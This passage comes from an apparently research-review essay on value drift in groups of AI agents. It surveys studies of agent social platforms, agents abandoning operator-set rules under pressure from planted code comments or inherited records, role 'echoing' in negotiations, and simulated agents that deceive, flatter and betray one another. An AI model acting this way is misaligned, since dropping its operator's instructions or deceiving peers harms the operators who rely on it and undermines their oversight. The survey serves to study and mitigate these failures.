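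Feng and colleagues also compared the posts that 9,214 agents wrote before and after their most upvoted post. Similarity to the agent's profile fell for 71% of them, and the average fell from 0.345 to 0.256. They interpret this as a response to social reward. But agents were moving away from their profiles anyway, so a comparison around any other date might also have shown a fall. Repeating the comparison around a randomly chosen post by each agent would show whether the votes mattered.

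A fashion for creating digital tokens also complicates the result. Templated commands for these tokens made up 57.2% of all posts in the dataset and 96% of posts on 9 February. An agent that began to post such commands would move away from its profile regardless of the votes it had received. Li, Li and Zhou's data end the day before that surge, which may be one reason they found less movement.

### Who joins a forum and who stays

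Li, Han and colleagues studied individual Moltbook forums over a longer period. Their archive covers 100 days, from 27 January to 6 May 2026, and contains 3.1 million posts by about 179,000 agents. They selected 42 forums with enough activity, totaling 377,018 posts, and measured how similar the posts in each forum were from week to week.

Posts became more alike in 23 of the 42 forums. This trend was statistically significant in 12 of them, and the opposite trend was significant in eight other forums. Convergence was faster in smaller, more specialised forums. Posts sampled from all 42 forums together became slightly more varied, and the forums' vocabularies grew further apart. A measure of the difference in word use between pairs of forums, which is 0 if both use each word at the same rate, rose from 0.39 to 0.52.

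The researchers then looked for the cause. If agents were adapting to their forums, long-standing members should have become more alike. In the 31 forums with enough agents active for at least ten weeks, these agents mostly did not. None of the forums that had converged overall showed significant convergence among them. (The study describes 18 weeks of observations, although 100 days is only a little over 14 weeks, so it is unclear exactly how long these agents were active.)

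New members' posts, by contrast, resembled the forum's from the start. Across 21,849 arrivals, newcomers' first posts had an average similarity of 0.47 to the forum they joined and 0.34 to a random other forum. They were more similar to their own forum in 41 of the 42 cases. Agents whose posts were closer to the forum's average also stayed slightly longer (3.69 weeks versus 3.40) and posted more often (8.1 times a week versus 6.8). Li, Han and colleagues conclude that forums developed their own language by attracting and keeping compatible agents.

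The high similarity on arrival is good evidence against slow adaptation, but a language model can also adapt immediately. If the text an agent receives includes the forum's name and recent posts, its first post in a cybersecurity forum will probably be about cybersecurity, whatever it usually writes about. Some of the similarity could therefore come from the forum's influence. Comparing an agent's first post with its posts in other forums would help test this, but Feng and colleagues found that about 86% of Moltbook agents took part in only one forum.

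Newcomers' good fit explains the differences between forums better than it explains why some forums became more uniform. To make a forum more uniform, later arrivals would have to fit better than earlier ones. Li, Han and colleagues argue that they do, because established forums have clearer identities to choose between, but an average over all arrivals cannot show this. Forums with more turnover also converged less, which is some evidence against new members driving the convergence. Long-standing members may have been a poor group in which to look for adaptation, because if compatible agents stay longer, those that stayed had the least need to change.

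Operators' instructions could still explain the whole pattern. The researchers had agents' public profiles but not their instructions. The profiles accounted for only 5.6% of the variation in how well first posts fitted their communities, but an agent with a one-line profile may have detailed instructions about what to discuss and where.

Posts closer to a forum's average content also received higher scores. Li, Li and Zhou found that agents do not adjust to votes. Together, these findings suggest that voting could change a community without changing any agent, for example because owners might switch off agents that get no attention.

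### A year on Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai is a platform similar to X whose users are all agents. Most begin with a backstory that serves as their persona, and each keeps a memory of its past posts and actions. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, analysed 7 million English posts that 32,000 agents made between April 2023 and May 2024. They report both homophily and social influence.

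To measure homophily, the researchers compared each agent's posts with those of agents it followed and agents it did not. The agents it followed were on average 1.91 times as similar to it as the others. The researchers calculated this month by month to capture similarity at the time of following, but their formula as written covers everyone an agent follows in a given month, including accounts it may have followed for a long time. The figure could therefore include some influence as well as selection.

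Hashemi and Macy looked for influence by tracking how the similarity between linked agents changed the longer they were connected. Similarity grew about sixfold in a year. The same growth appeared among 4,805 agents without backstories, so it does not depend on backstories. Agents with backstories also moved away from them over time.

Similarity at the time of following cannot by itself explain why linked agents became more alike later. But the researchers report no comparison curve for unlinked agents, so the growth in similarity does not show that the links caused it. Unlinked agents may have become more alike too, perhaps because the platform had changed the underlying model. The platform's posts became easier for a commercial detector to recognise as AI-generated, which is some sign of a general change. Agents could also unfollow one another, so the pairs still linked after a year may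 have been the most compatible ones.

The study also tested whether information about an agent's neighbours helps predict its political leaning. With the backstory alone, the prediction scored 64.2 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy. Adding the neighbours' posts and opinions raised the score to 69.2. The improvement could arise because neighbours influence an agent or because agents choose neighbours who resemble them.

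To separate social influence from the tendency to connect with similar people in human networks, Aral and colleagues matched people who had certain connections with similar people who did not, and compared what happened to them. The year of data from Chirper.ai would suit this approach. Hashemi and Macy's study is descriptive, apart from a trial of a prompt against harmful posts, and they say it does not establish causes.

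#### Politics on Chirper.ai

To study ideology, Hashemi and Macy selected posts containing political keywords and had three versions of GPT-4o mini classify them, one each from a liberal, a conservative and a moderate perspective. By majority vote, 42,627 posts were liberal, 16,548 conservative and 7,106 moderate. Of the 1,988 agents with at least five political posts and a clear leaning, 1,678 were liberal and 310 were conservative. Hashemi and Macy then compared whom these agents followed with published figures for human networks.

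| Measure | Chirper.ai | Human networks |
|---|---|---|
| Links between opposing sides, relative to chance | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Links within the same side, relative to chance | 1.23 | 1.40 |
| One-sidedness of an agent's followings ("polarisation") | 0.78 | 0.33 to 0.42 |
| Preference for one's own side (assortativity) | 0.13 | 0.58 |

The polarisation figure measures how far the accounts an agent follows depart from an even political split. It is less striking than it looks because 84% of the agents in this network were liberal. If the score runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for following only one side, an agent that followed others at random would score about 0.69.

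Links between opposing political sides were only about a third as common as chance would predict. But assortativity, which accounts for how many links each side has, was much lower than among people. The two measures probably differ because conservative agents had few links of any kind. The agents were therefore probably less politically divided than the first measure suggests.

Hashemi and Macy also report two opposed groups in posts about humans, one favourable and one hostile. They scored each agent from -1 to +1 by averaging its posts on the subject. An agent with only one such post can score only -1, 0 or +1, so occasional posters could produce much of this division. The most hostile hashtag, #KillAllHumans, involved 91 agents, compared with 1,833 for #AIRights. These results describe the overall state of the network, not how individual agents' views changed, so they don't show whether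 agents became more extreme through contact with similar ones.

### Choosing contacts by a label

Models prefer similar contacts even when those contacts cannot influence them. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, had four models make more than a million choices about whom to link to. Each time, the model played a new member of a social network who had one stated characteristic, such as being liberal or conservative. It saw up to 50 existing members, each labelled with the same kind of characteristic and their number of connections, and chose a few to link to.

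When the labels were missing, the models mostly chose the members with the most connections. Adding labels led them to choose some members who were less connected but more similar. For most characteristics, between 80% and 100% of links joined members of the same category, compared with about half if the models had ignored the labels. Political orientation had the strongest effect, and gender and education had the weakest. GPT-4o mini sorted almost completely by most labels, and Gemini 1.5 Flash sorted the least.

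The models exchanged no messages and kept no memory between choices, so the clusters came entirely from selection. This makes selection a plausible explanation for clusters on real platforms. However, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave the models little else to base their choices on, and the prompt opened by stating the new member's own characteristic. Agents that can read a potential contact's posts may give much less weight to a political label. In experiments by Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues, agents chose peers based on what those peers wrote, and only some models clearly preferred similar peers.

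*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports that Moltbook's network forms communities that are more clearly separated than those in random networks whose agents have the same numbers of links. Such communities could form without agents influencing one another, either because agents connect with similar agents or because forums bring together agents writing about the same subject.

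### Topics, owners and memory

Most of these studies measure language, which can change without any change in values. An agent that switches from writing about household budgets to writing about cats has drifted a long way by Li, Li and Zhou's measure, though it may be as cautious with money as before. An agent might also start recommending risky loans in posts that use much the same words, and its vectors would barely move. Some simulations track values more directly. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) scores agents' value positions and finds that few change, while *MicroVerse* (2026) records how agents revise their own written statements of values and moral boundaries.

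#### People behind the accounts

It is also uncertain how much of Moltbook's content came from agents acting on their own. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites security researchers who found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents the platform claimed, or about 88 each. If one owner gives dozens of agents the same instructions and sends them to the same forum, they will resemble each other even if they never influence each other. A security flaw also let people post as any agent.

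Ning Li used the timing of posts to estimate how much humans were involved. Many Moltbook agents run on software that activates them at regular intervals, usually four hours or more, so irregular posting may mean a person is prompting the agent. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li took as a sign of autonomy, and 54.8% scored above 1, taken as a sign of human influence. The remaining 29.9% were unclear.

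Timing is an imperfect guide to owners' involvement, because a technical fault or an unusual schedule could also make posts irregular. The scores were not significantly related to promotional content or to owners' characteristics. But after a 44-hour shutdown, when owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, irregular accounts returned first, which is consistent with their owners being more involved. Even if the estimate is rough, involvement on this scale is a problem for studies of drift. An owner who gives an agent new instructions can make it appear to drift, and one who keeps returning it to the same subject can prevent drift that would otherwise occur.

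#### What an agent can carry forward

The studies disagree about which agents have a memory that could preserve what they picked up from others. Li, Li and Zhou say that Moltbook agents have memory and Chirper.ai agents do not. Hashemi and Macy say that every Chirper.ai agent has a memory, and Li, Han and colleagues say that Moltbook agents do not appear to have an explicit memory of their own past. Operators configure their own Moltbook agents, so memory may vary from one agent to the next. If most Moltbook agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones, it would be unsurprising that reading a post has no effect on what they write days later.

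The length of the studies may also matter. The study that reports influence followed agents for a year, while Li, Li and Zhou had less than two weeks of data, which is too short a period to show influence that builds up over months. Li, Han and colleagues' 100-day archive makes this explanation less convincing, because their long-standing members had several months to grow more alike and mostly did not.

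## Whether shifts in opinion are drift from an operator's intended values

Most experiments on agent communities measure shifts in opinion on public issues such as gun control or subsidies for electric vehicles. Few operators care what their agents think about these issues, but they do care if similar shifts affect the priorities they have set. A study of opinions cannot by itself show whether this happens.

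A railway company might use five agents to buy spare parts. Its instructions put safety before cost, so an agent must choose a part with a valid safety certificate even if an uncertified one is cheaper. All five agents run on the same model, which tends to favor cheaper options, and they mostly read one another's messages. If this like-minded cluster becomes more extreme about cutting costs, the company could end up with uncertified brake pads.

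Opinion studies support that worry only if the shift concerns something the operator specified, lasts beyond the conversation, and affects what the agents do. A lasting change in what the agents say about safety would already count as value drift by definition, but the company cares about what they say mainly because it may show what they will buy.

### How a change in one agent's values spreads

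*VALUEFLOW* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026) measured values instead of opinions. The researchers wrote ten yes-or-no questions about behaviour for each of 56 values from the Schwartz Value Survey, a psychological questionnaire that covers values such as equality and self-discipline. Another model scored every answer from 0 to 10, where 10 means the strongest support for the value. To disturb an agent, the researchers showed it answers from extra agents prompted to support or reject one value as strongly as possible.

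Their first measure is an agent's susceptibility. A target agent read the answers of five others, and the researchers varied the values those answers expressed. They then fitted a line:

agent's score = β × (average score of the answers it read) + c

The slope β measures an agent's susceptibility to its peers. (Other researchers used the same letter for conformity and for the pull of a model's leaning.) If β is 0.6 and the peers' average falls from 8 to 3, the agent's score falls by 3. Averaged over all 56 values, β was 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B, 0.56 for Qwen3-8B, 0.45 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.41 for GPT-4o and 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B.

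Because all these averages are below 1, a group's score settles at c / (1 - β), wherever it started, if every agent keeps following the same line. With β = 0.6 and c = 3.2, the group settles at 8. If a disturbance pushed its score down to 3, the score would rise to 5, then 6.2, then 6.9, and so on back towards 8. The group would then be returning to the model's own leaning, and like-minded agents could not keep pushing one another further outward. However, the line comes from tests with strongly disturbed peers and may not describe agents that mildly encourage one another.

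A test by Liu, Liu and Shen is consistent with this. They arranged agents in layers of five, had each later layer read the previous layer's answers, and disturbed only the first layer. Scores for a value with a β of 0.98 stayed shifted through the later layers, while scores for one with a β of 0.28 returned to normal almost at once.

Among Qwen3-8B agents, the values of preserving one's public image, being influential and detachment shifted easily, while true friendship, self-discipline and social power hardly shifted. The researchers attribute this difference to widely shared values being more stable. Social power is an odd example of a widely shared value, though, and its score may instead be stable because the model consistently rejects it.

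The second measure, system susceptibility, is the average change in the final agents' scores divided by the size of the disturbance. If a disturbance of 5 points shifts the final answers by 1 point on average, the system susceptibility is 0.2. Liu, Liu and Shen disturbed one agent at a time in chains, trees, stars, meshes and layered networks. The disturbance had more effect when the agent was central and when its influence could reach more of the final agents, directly or through others. It had less effect when the agent also read many undisturbed peers, because their answers diluted the disturbance. In the railway's team, a change would therefore be riskiest if it started with a lead buyer whose messages all the others read, and a team closed to outsiders would lose some of the dilution.

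Agents also shifted more when their peers supported the same value in varied ways than when the peers' answers were nearly identical. Copies of one agent may therefore influence one another less than agents who reach the same view in different ways do.

*VALUEFLOW* provides only partial evidence of drift from an operator's intended values. It scored the values agents expressed when questioned, but no operator had told them to hold those values. The networks also had no feedback loops and the agents had no lasting memory, so the experiment could not show whether a shift would persist.

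*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* comes closer to a like-minded group, because its agents were copies of one model. After discussing each dilemma for six rounds and then reflecting on it privately, the agents were more willing to accept breaking a moral rule when someone had to directly harm a person to help others. They did not shift this way when the harm was indirect, such as by flipping a switch. According to the study, human groups shift in the same direction because they pay more attention to consequences, whereas the models gave less weight to moral norms or became more impartial between people. Many operators would want an agent to respect a rule against harming people, so this shift is more worrying than one on electric vehicles. However, the agents were judging stories and had no operator's rule to follow.

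### Rules that the operator did specify

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) did give agents such rules. Each agent worked through 12 programming tasks under an instruction to put one value ahead of another, such as efficiency ahead of security. In some runs, the code contained comments urging the agent to break the instruction. Some looked like tips from a colleague and others like notices from the legal department. The researchers checked the code for violations and ran each condition ten times on GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1.

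Agents broke some rules much more readily than others. GPT-5 mini, told to favour efficiency while comments urged security, violated its instruction in every run by the ninth task. When the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured efficiency, violations were rare. Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini also gave up a rule that favoured useful data over privacy but kept one that favoured privacy, though Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes gave up the privacy rule.

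An operator's instruction can therefore lose influence over an agent during a task, and the direction in which the agent drifts depends partly on the values the model learned in training. If the railway's agents run on a model like GPT-5 mini, their training might help the company, because this model tended to protect security, which resembles safety. A model that learned in training to cut costs would be a greater risk to the company.

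These agents worked alone, so the study shows that written pressure can weaken an instruction, but not that like-minded agents produce such pressure. Some violations also occurred without any hostile comments. In a second check for deliberate violations, another model did not confirm some of these, so the agents may have been unable to follow the instruction, which would not be a change in their priorities.

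### Agents that never took on their assigned values

An agent can also have the wrong values from the beginning. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury gave each of 1,238 agents the background and values of a respondent to the World Values Survey, a large international survey. They described values on two scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from survival (an emphasis on economic and physical security) to self-expression.

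The agents held 3,895 conversations in pairs, about six per agent, on subjects such as water limits for farmers and automation in shops. After each conversation, a summary of what the agent had said and how its views might have changed went into its memory. Another model then judged which values each agent had expressed in its first two conversations and over its whole history.

| Model | Agents that expressed their assigned values at the start | Agents that drifted later |
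|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% |

More than half the agents failed at the start, and only about 2% to 6% drifted afterwards. These figures use a strict standard, under which an agent with a traditional persona fails if it sounds balanced. Under a looser standard that accepts balanced answers, GPT-4o agents succeeded 52.5% of the time, and drift fell to between 0.8% and 2.4%.

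The share of agents that were both traditional and survival-oriented was 10.3% as assigned, but ended at 18.4% with GPT-4o, 37.2% with Gemini and 39.2% with Gemma. Most of this difference must have been there from the start, because the agents drifted so little after the first two conversations. Comparing only the assigned and final values would therefore overstate the drift. The topics may have contributed to the difference, since an agent that discusses pay, prices or unemployment benefits will naturally talk about economic security.

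The content of the personas also mattered. In a test with 82 agents, when Atif and colleagues removed the demographic details and left only the values, the share of GPT-4o agents that expressed their assigned values rose to 71%. Agents told to be persuasive had roughly three to five times the odds of failing, perhaps because they chose whatever arguments seemed most likely to win.

The low rates of drift offer limited reassurance. The final judgment covered an agent's whole history, including the first two conversations, so a change in the last few conversations could go unnoticed. The researchers also paired agents at random across cultures, so agents had no like-minded cluster to reinforce their values. The rate of drift inside such a cluster could be higher or lower.

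### Changes that outlast the conversation

The stored text that carries a shift into later work could be the agent's own memory or a record that another agent left behind.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested records of this kind in a simulated stock market. They told agents to maximise profit, but also gave them news and messages urging them to invest in low-emission companies. GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal within 30 steps, while the newer models kept to it almost entirely. When the newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini, with its drifted decisions still in the text they received, several drifted too, including Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only GPT-5.1 kept to its goal consistently across the versions of the experiment.

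A company could therefore test an agent, find that it follows its instructions under pressure, and still see it drift after it inherits a colleague's unfinished work. In a like-minded team, that work might contain decisions by several agents that all made the same compromise.

An agent's own memory may have a similar effect. *Layered Mutability* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers edited an agent's description of itself, let the agent build up 50 memory items, and then restored the original description. Restoring it brought the agent's answers only slightly closer to the original ones. The memory may have preserved the change, although the paper says the result could also come from how the difference was measured.

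A stored preference can also affect unrelated work. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave agents memories of a user's private habits, such as always choosing the cheapest option, and then a professional task in a field like healthcare or finance. They examined the settings the agents chose when using tools, such as how thoroughly to check data before a large update. Across eight models, agents changed between 38% and 83% of the critical settings for the worse, compared with 5% to 12% when the memories were neutral.

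These rates describe unfavourable cases, because Dabas and colleagues repeatedly revised their 105 scenarios to produce as much of the effect as possible. But the effect also appeared with three widely used memory systems, which often stored a preference as a general rule and left out the situation it came from. For example, a system might store a preference for the cheapest stationery as a preference for the cheapest option, which an agent could then apply when buying brake pads.

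The memories in this experiment came from users, so it doesn't show that agents would write such notes for one another, but it does show that a few lines of text can persist after a conversation and change a later action. A like-minded team could therefore plausibly drift through its shared notes, even if the agents' answers to questions about safety never changed.

### Changes in words and changes in action

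Agents may copy one another's language without adopting the same position. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026) tracked both language and position in groups of 50 Llama 3.2 agents. Up to ten agents held a fixed opinion of +2 on a scale from -2 to +2. The others started between -1 and +1, read every agent's opinion and reasons, and could move one step in each of ten rounds. The table shows how far these other agents moved on average towards the fixed agents' side.

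| Fixed agents | AI safety regulation | Vaccine mandates | Stricter immigration policy | Climate action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 1.55 | 1.51 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 1.49 | 1.89 | 1.91 | 1.92 |

On three of the topics, agents moved towards agreement even without fixed agents, so part of the shift came from the model's own leaning or from a general tendency to agree. Because all the fixed agents were also on the side of agreement, the experiment cannot separate their influence from either tendency.

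The researchers also measured how closely the other agents' reasons resembled those of the fixed agents. They conclude that wording converged more than opinion, and that someone who read only the messages would overestimate how far the group agreed. The best support comes from AI safety regulation, where opinions moved only moderately with four fixed agents, while on the other topics they moved at least half of the possible distance. It is also hard to say whether wording or opinion converged more, because text similarity and steps on an opinion scale have no common unit.

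The warning is still useful for the railway company. If its agents all start writing about savings in the same enthusiastic tone, their priorities may have changed, or they may only have picked up one another's phrases. The company would have to look at their orders to tell which.

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured stated beliefs and behaviour separately. They paired models that disagreed about a moral dilemma or a safety question, had them debate it for ten rounds, and compared their positions before and after. To measure behaviour, they asked a model what it would do or had it choose between simulated tools, where each choice implied a position. GPT-5 changed its stated belief in 54.7% of cases and its behaviour in 40.6%. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 24.9% and 40.0%.

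Stated beliefs thus overestimated behavioural change for one model and underestimated it for the other. In tests where one model tried to persuade another, stated beliefs changed early, while behaviour changed more as the conversation continued. A short experiment that relies on questionnaires could therefore miss much of the change in behaviour. However, the models in these debates were opponents, and the researchers questioned them while the debate was still in their context. The results link changes in opinion to changes in behaviour but do not show that either would last.

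An agent's answers to a questionnaire may be a poor guide to how it acts, even when it has had no discussion with other agents. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,335 tasks in which an agent must use tools and two values conflict. It scores the steps the agent takes, not how the agent describes its values. The researchers also gave four models the same items as multiple-choice questions and as tasks, and the models' priorities differed considerably between the two. The software that connects a model to its tools also affected which values the model favoured. An operator that moves its agents to new software might therefore see a change in the values they act on, even if no agent has influenced another.

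*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found a similar gap in people. Ten models and 47 human participants filled in a questionnaire about their values and then chose what to do in everyday scenarios. In both groups, the answers matched the choices only weakly.

### Agents that adopt their partner's role

*Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) studied negotiations between agents with different interests. A customer agent booked a hotel room, bought a car or ordered supplies, and a seller agent tried to earn as much as possible. The researchers call it echoing when an agent abandons its role and begins to talk or decide like its partner. In one example, the customer agent proposed a room package as if it worked for the hotel, and the hotel's agent accepted.

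The study covered more than 2,500 conversations across 66 configurations, each pairing one of 22 versions of the customer agent with one of three sellers. Echoing rates ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the model and the type of deal. Models that reasoned before answering echoed in 32.8% of conversations on average, compared with 37.7% for the others, and more reasoning effort made no difference. The first sign of echoing appeared at about the eighth turn.

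Clearer instructions helped only some models. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64% to 73% of conversations, even with instructions that it represented only the customer. Having GPT and Claude agents state their role with every message reduced the average echoing rate to about 9%. Many agents may therefore have lost track of their role in a long conversation rather than come to prefer the other side's goals.

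Most models echoed least often when ordering supplies, the setting closest to the railway's. GPT-4o agents, for example, echoed in 17% of these conversations and 58% of those about car sales.

Echoing departs from what the operator specified, because the agent's role and goals were in its prompt. It can also affect what the agent does. About 93% of the negotiations ended in a deal, and Shekkizhar and colleagues looked for echoing only among these, so an operator that counted completed purchases would not have noticed the problem. But the model that judged the conversations counted language as well as decisions as echoing, so the rates don't show how often a customer got a worse deal.

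The experiment did not test whether the agents carried their new role into the next negotiation. If an agent starts afresh each time, echoing is a repeated failure rather than value drift. The echoing also arose when agents talked to a partner with opposite interests. It might be rarer in a like-minded cluster, where partners have the same role, so these results give no reason to expect that separating agents into such clusters would make echoing worse.

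### What a community with different values does

The studies of action so far looked at one or two agents at a time. *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined a whole community in CIVA, a simulation built by researchers at Renmin University, Microsoft Research Asia and Zhejiang University. Its 25 GPT-4o agents worked in three factories and needed a certain amount of resources each day to survive. They could send messages, give resources away, attack one another or look for a better workplace. The researchers used prompts to strengthen or remove one of ten basic values in some or all of the agents.

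Removing either benevolence (concern for the welfare of others) or security from the agents' values made the population collapse quickly. The community could normally lose an estimated 19 agents and still recover, but only about 5 without benevolence. Strengthening the value of power made agents betray and deceive one another more. In one case, an agent sent friendly messages to a weaker one before attacking it.

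The values' effects were not always what one would expect from their names. Benevolence was associated with more flattery, and removing tradition made the community more stable.

Outcomes worsened sharply when about a quarter of the agents lacked benevolence, whereas the effect of power was abrupt when about three quarters of the agents valued it more strongly. A team may therefore be unsafe even if most of its members still hold the intended values. These thresholds depend on the model and on the simulation's harsh conditions, in which agents that do not cooperate may starve.

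Zhang and colleagues assigned the changed values, so the agents did not pick them up from one another. CIVA therefore shows what could happen after values have drifted, but it cannot show that like-minded company would make them drift. Other experiments follow antisocial behaviour as it spreads between agents in games. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 to identify betrayal, deception and flattery in the records, so those results are less certain than the population counts.

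### Drift and faulty setup in the purchasing team

The railway company should first find out whether its agents ever put safety before cost. Before the agents read any messages, it can give each one the same test orders, in which the cheapest part always lacks a certificate. If the agents buy many uncertified parts at this stage, the setup is faulty because their cost-cutting habit has outweighed the safety instruction from the start. Similarly, most of Atif and colleagues' agents never expressed their assigned values.

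Vague instructions are another setup fault that can be mistaken for drift. "Safety before cost" does not specify whether an agent should pay twice as much for a part that exceeds the required standard. Agents that always buy the cheapest certified part may disappoint the company, but they have not drifted. Menon and colleagues found a real case in their stock market, where GPT-5-mini seemed to fall short of its goal until they stated explicitly in the prompt that the budget it had to use included the shares it already held.

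If the agents pass the first test, the company can repeat it a month later. It should leave their memories in place, test them outside any team conversation, and count the orders that break the rule instead of asking the agents about their priorities. It also needs two comparison groups, one of agents that spent the month alone but wrote as many messages, and one mixed team in which some agents have no habit of cutting costs. The table gives invented results for the share of test orders that break the rule.

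| All agents, day 1 | Alone, day 30 | Mixed team, day 30 | Like-minded team, day 30 | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | Faulty setup and no drift |
| 2% | 25% | 25% | 25% | Drift that happens without peers |
| 2% | 2% | 25% | 25% | Drift through discussion with any peers |
| 2% | 2% | 2% | 25% | Drift through discussion with like-minded peers |

Faulty setup and drift can also occur together. If all the agents break the rule in 40% of orders on the first day, and only the like-minded team has reached 60% a month later, the company has to correct its instructions and deal with the team's effect. None of the studies described above made all these comparisons with a rule an operator had set.

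A lapse in one negotiation would not be drift, and neither would higher spending after the company itself raises the price it will pay for certified parts.

A rule that gets lost in a summary is harder to classify. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) gives an example from programming, in which a ban on deleting files outside one folder turns into an instruction to clean up irrelevant files. In the railway's team, one agent might shorten "buy only certified brake pads" to "buy good brake pads" in the team's shared notes. The team then buys uncertified pads for months, although none of the agents has come to care less about safety. This is value drift, because the agents' actions have moved lastingly away from what the company wants. The cause is a bad summary, and a more varied team would not restore the word "certified". The agents' shared preference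 for saving money could still make the result worse, since all five would probably read "good" as "good enough".

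## Measures against drift in separated groups of agents

Most proposed measures against drift change either an agent's prompt or which other agents it receives messages from. Researchers have tested few of them on like-minded clusters, so an operator often has to infer from results in other settings whether a measure will help, and then check whether it did.

### Measuring each group where it works

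An agent that behaves well alone may behave differently in a team. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams running on the same model. Ten tasks asked for business proposals, such as a plan to raise a bank's profits, and two asked for software. With Claude Opus 4.1, an older Anthropic model, teams served the business goals better but scored lower on ethics. Another model graded the proposals against Anthropic's published principles for Claude, and teams scored 0.48 lower than single agents on a scale from 0 to 1.

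With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap shrank to about 0.05 on the proposals and nearly disappeared on a hospital treatment task, but it stayed at 0.14 on a news recommendation task. Teams using GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 mini showed no general gap. A good result for a single agent, or for a team on one task, is therefore weak evidence of how a team will do on another task.

In some of the proposal teams, agents with narrow assignments ignored emails that raised ethical concerns, and then stopped writing to the agents that had sent them. Nobody had separated the agents, but those still in contact had in effect become a more like-minded group, which a test of any one agent could not have revealed.

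The teams also divided up the work, so comparing them with a single agent does not show how much the messages mattered. A no-discussion control would remove only the peers' messages and keep the division of work and the amount of writing the same.

An operator with several clusters should report each one separately. Suppose the railway company has two purchasing teams of equal size. On the first day, one team breaks the certificate rule in 2% of test orders and the other in 12%. A month later, the first team breaks it in 12% and the second in 2%. The average is 7% both times, so a report that gave only the average would miss the first team's sixfold rise.

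*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* includes a measure that avoids this cancellation, the average distance agents moved regardless of direction. In the railway example, this average would be 10 percentage points if every agent moved with its team. Agent-level results also showed that when groups with committed personas collapsed, most of their members had moved. Operators still need the cluster figures, because distance alone doesn't show whether a team got better or worse.

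Agents can also tell their team something different from what they would say in private. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), 80% of the agents in each group had prompts that gave them a private belief against a policy and an instruction to share their thoughts "while fitting in". With GPT-4o-mini and groups of ten, the conformity rate was 64.7%. Because the instruction strongly encouraged conformity, this result is weak evidence of how often agents hide a view unprompted. It does show that a team's messages can look unanimous even when the agents' prompts gave them different beliefs, which is a good reason to question agents in private as well.

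### Reminders in the prompt

In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) tried repeating instructions to counter their fading during long conversations, and found that this often made matters worse. They use "misalignment contagion" to mean the spread of bad behaviour from one model to another through interaction alone.

Three agents played five rounds of a game. In each round, every agent sent a short message and then chose whether to cooperate with each of the others. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two agents that cooperate get 3 points each and two that defect get 1 each, but if only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets none. The researchers also used chicken, in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both, and stag hunt, in which mutual cooperation gives the most points but an agent that cooperates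 alone gets none. They ran more than 3,500 games on four open models.

Before and after each game, the agents answered yes-or-no questions about 12 traits. An agent's score for a trait, from 0 to 1, is the share of its answers that fit the trait. In some groups, all three agents had the same prompt, which called them competitive game players. In the mixed groups, one agent had that prompt, a second also had instructions to value cooperation and honesty, and a third had instructions to win by any means, including lies. The researchers tracked only the agent with the ordinary prompt. The table shows how its score for Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends, changed over a game.

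| Condition | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5-72B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three identical agents | +0.14 | +0.06 | -0.09 | 0.00 |
| Mixed group | +0.25 | +0.36 | -0.08 | +0.01 |
| Mixed group, prompt repeated every turn | +0.38 | +0.45 | +0.07 | +0.02 |
| Mixed group, trait reminders every turn | -0.02 | +0.04 | -0.19 | +0.01 |
| Mixed group, trait reminders in about half the turns | +0.11 | +0.17 | -0.12 | +0.02 |
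| Mixed group, trait reminders in about a quarter of the turns | +0.26 | +0.39 | -0.05 | +0.07 |

DeepSeek and Llama agents became more antisocial, especially in mixed groups, while Qwen agents became less antisocial and gpt-oss agents hardly changed. The groups of identical agents most resemble a like-minded cluster. Llama agents' agreeableness fell by 0.17 in these groups, compared with 0.32 in mixed ones. But no agents either answered the questions twice without playing or played against a fixed program, so the competition itself may have caused the change among identical agents.

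Chang and colleagues think repeating the prompt failed because the prompt leaves out much of a model's initial character, such as its agreeableness. The wording may also have contributed, since each repetition told the agent that it was a competitive player. Repeating a prompt that states the operator's intended values could work better. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' negotiations, for instance, agents lost their roles much less often when each message restated those roles.

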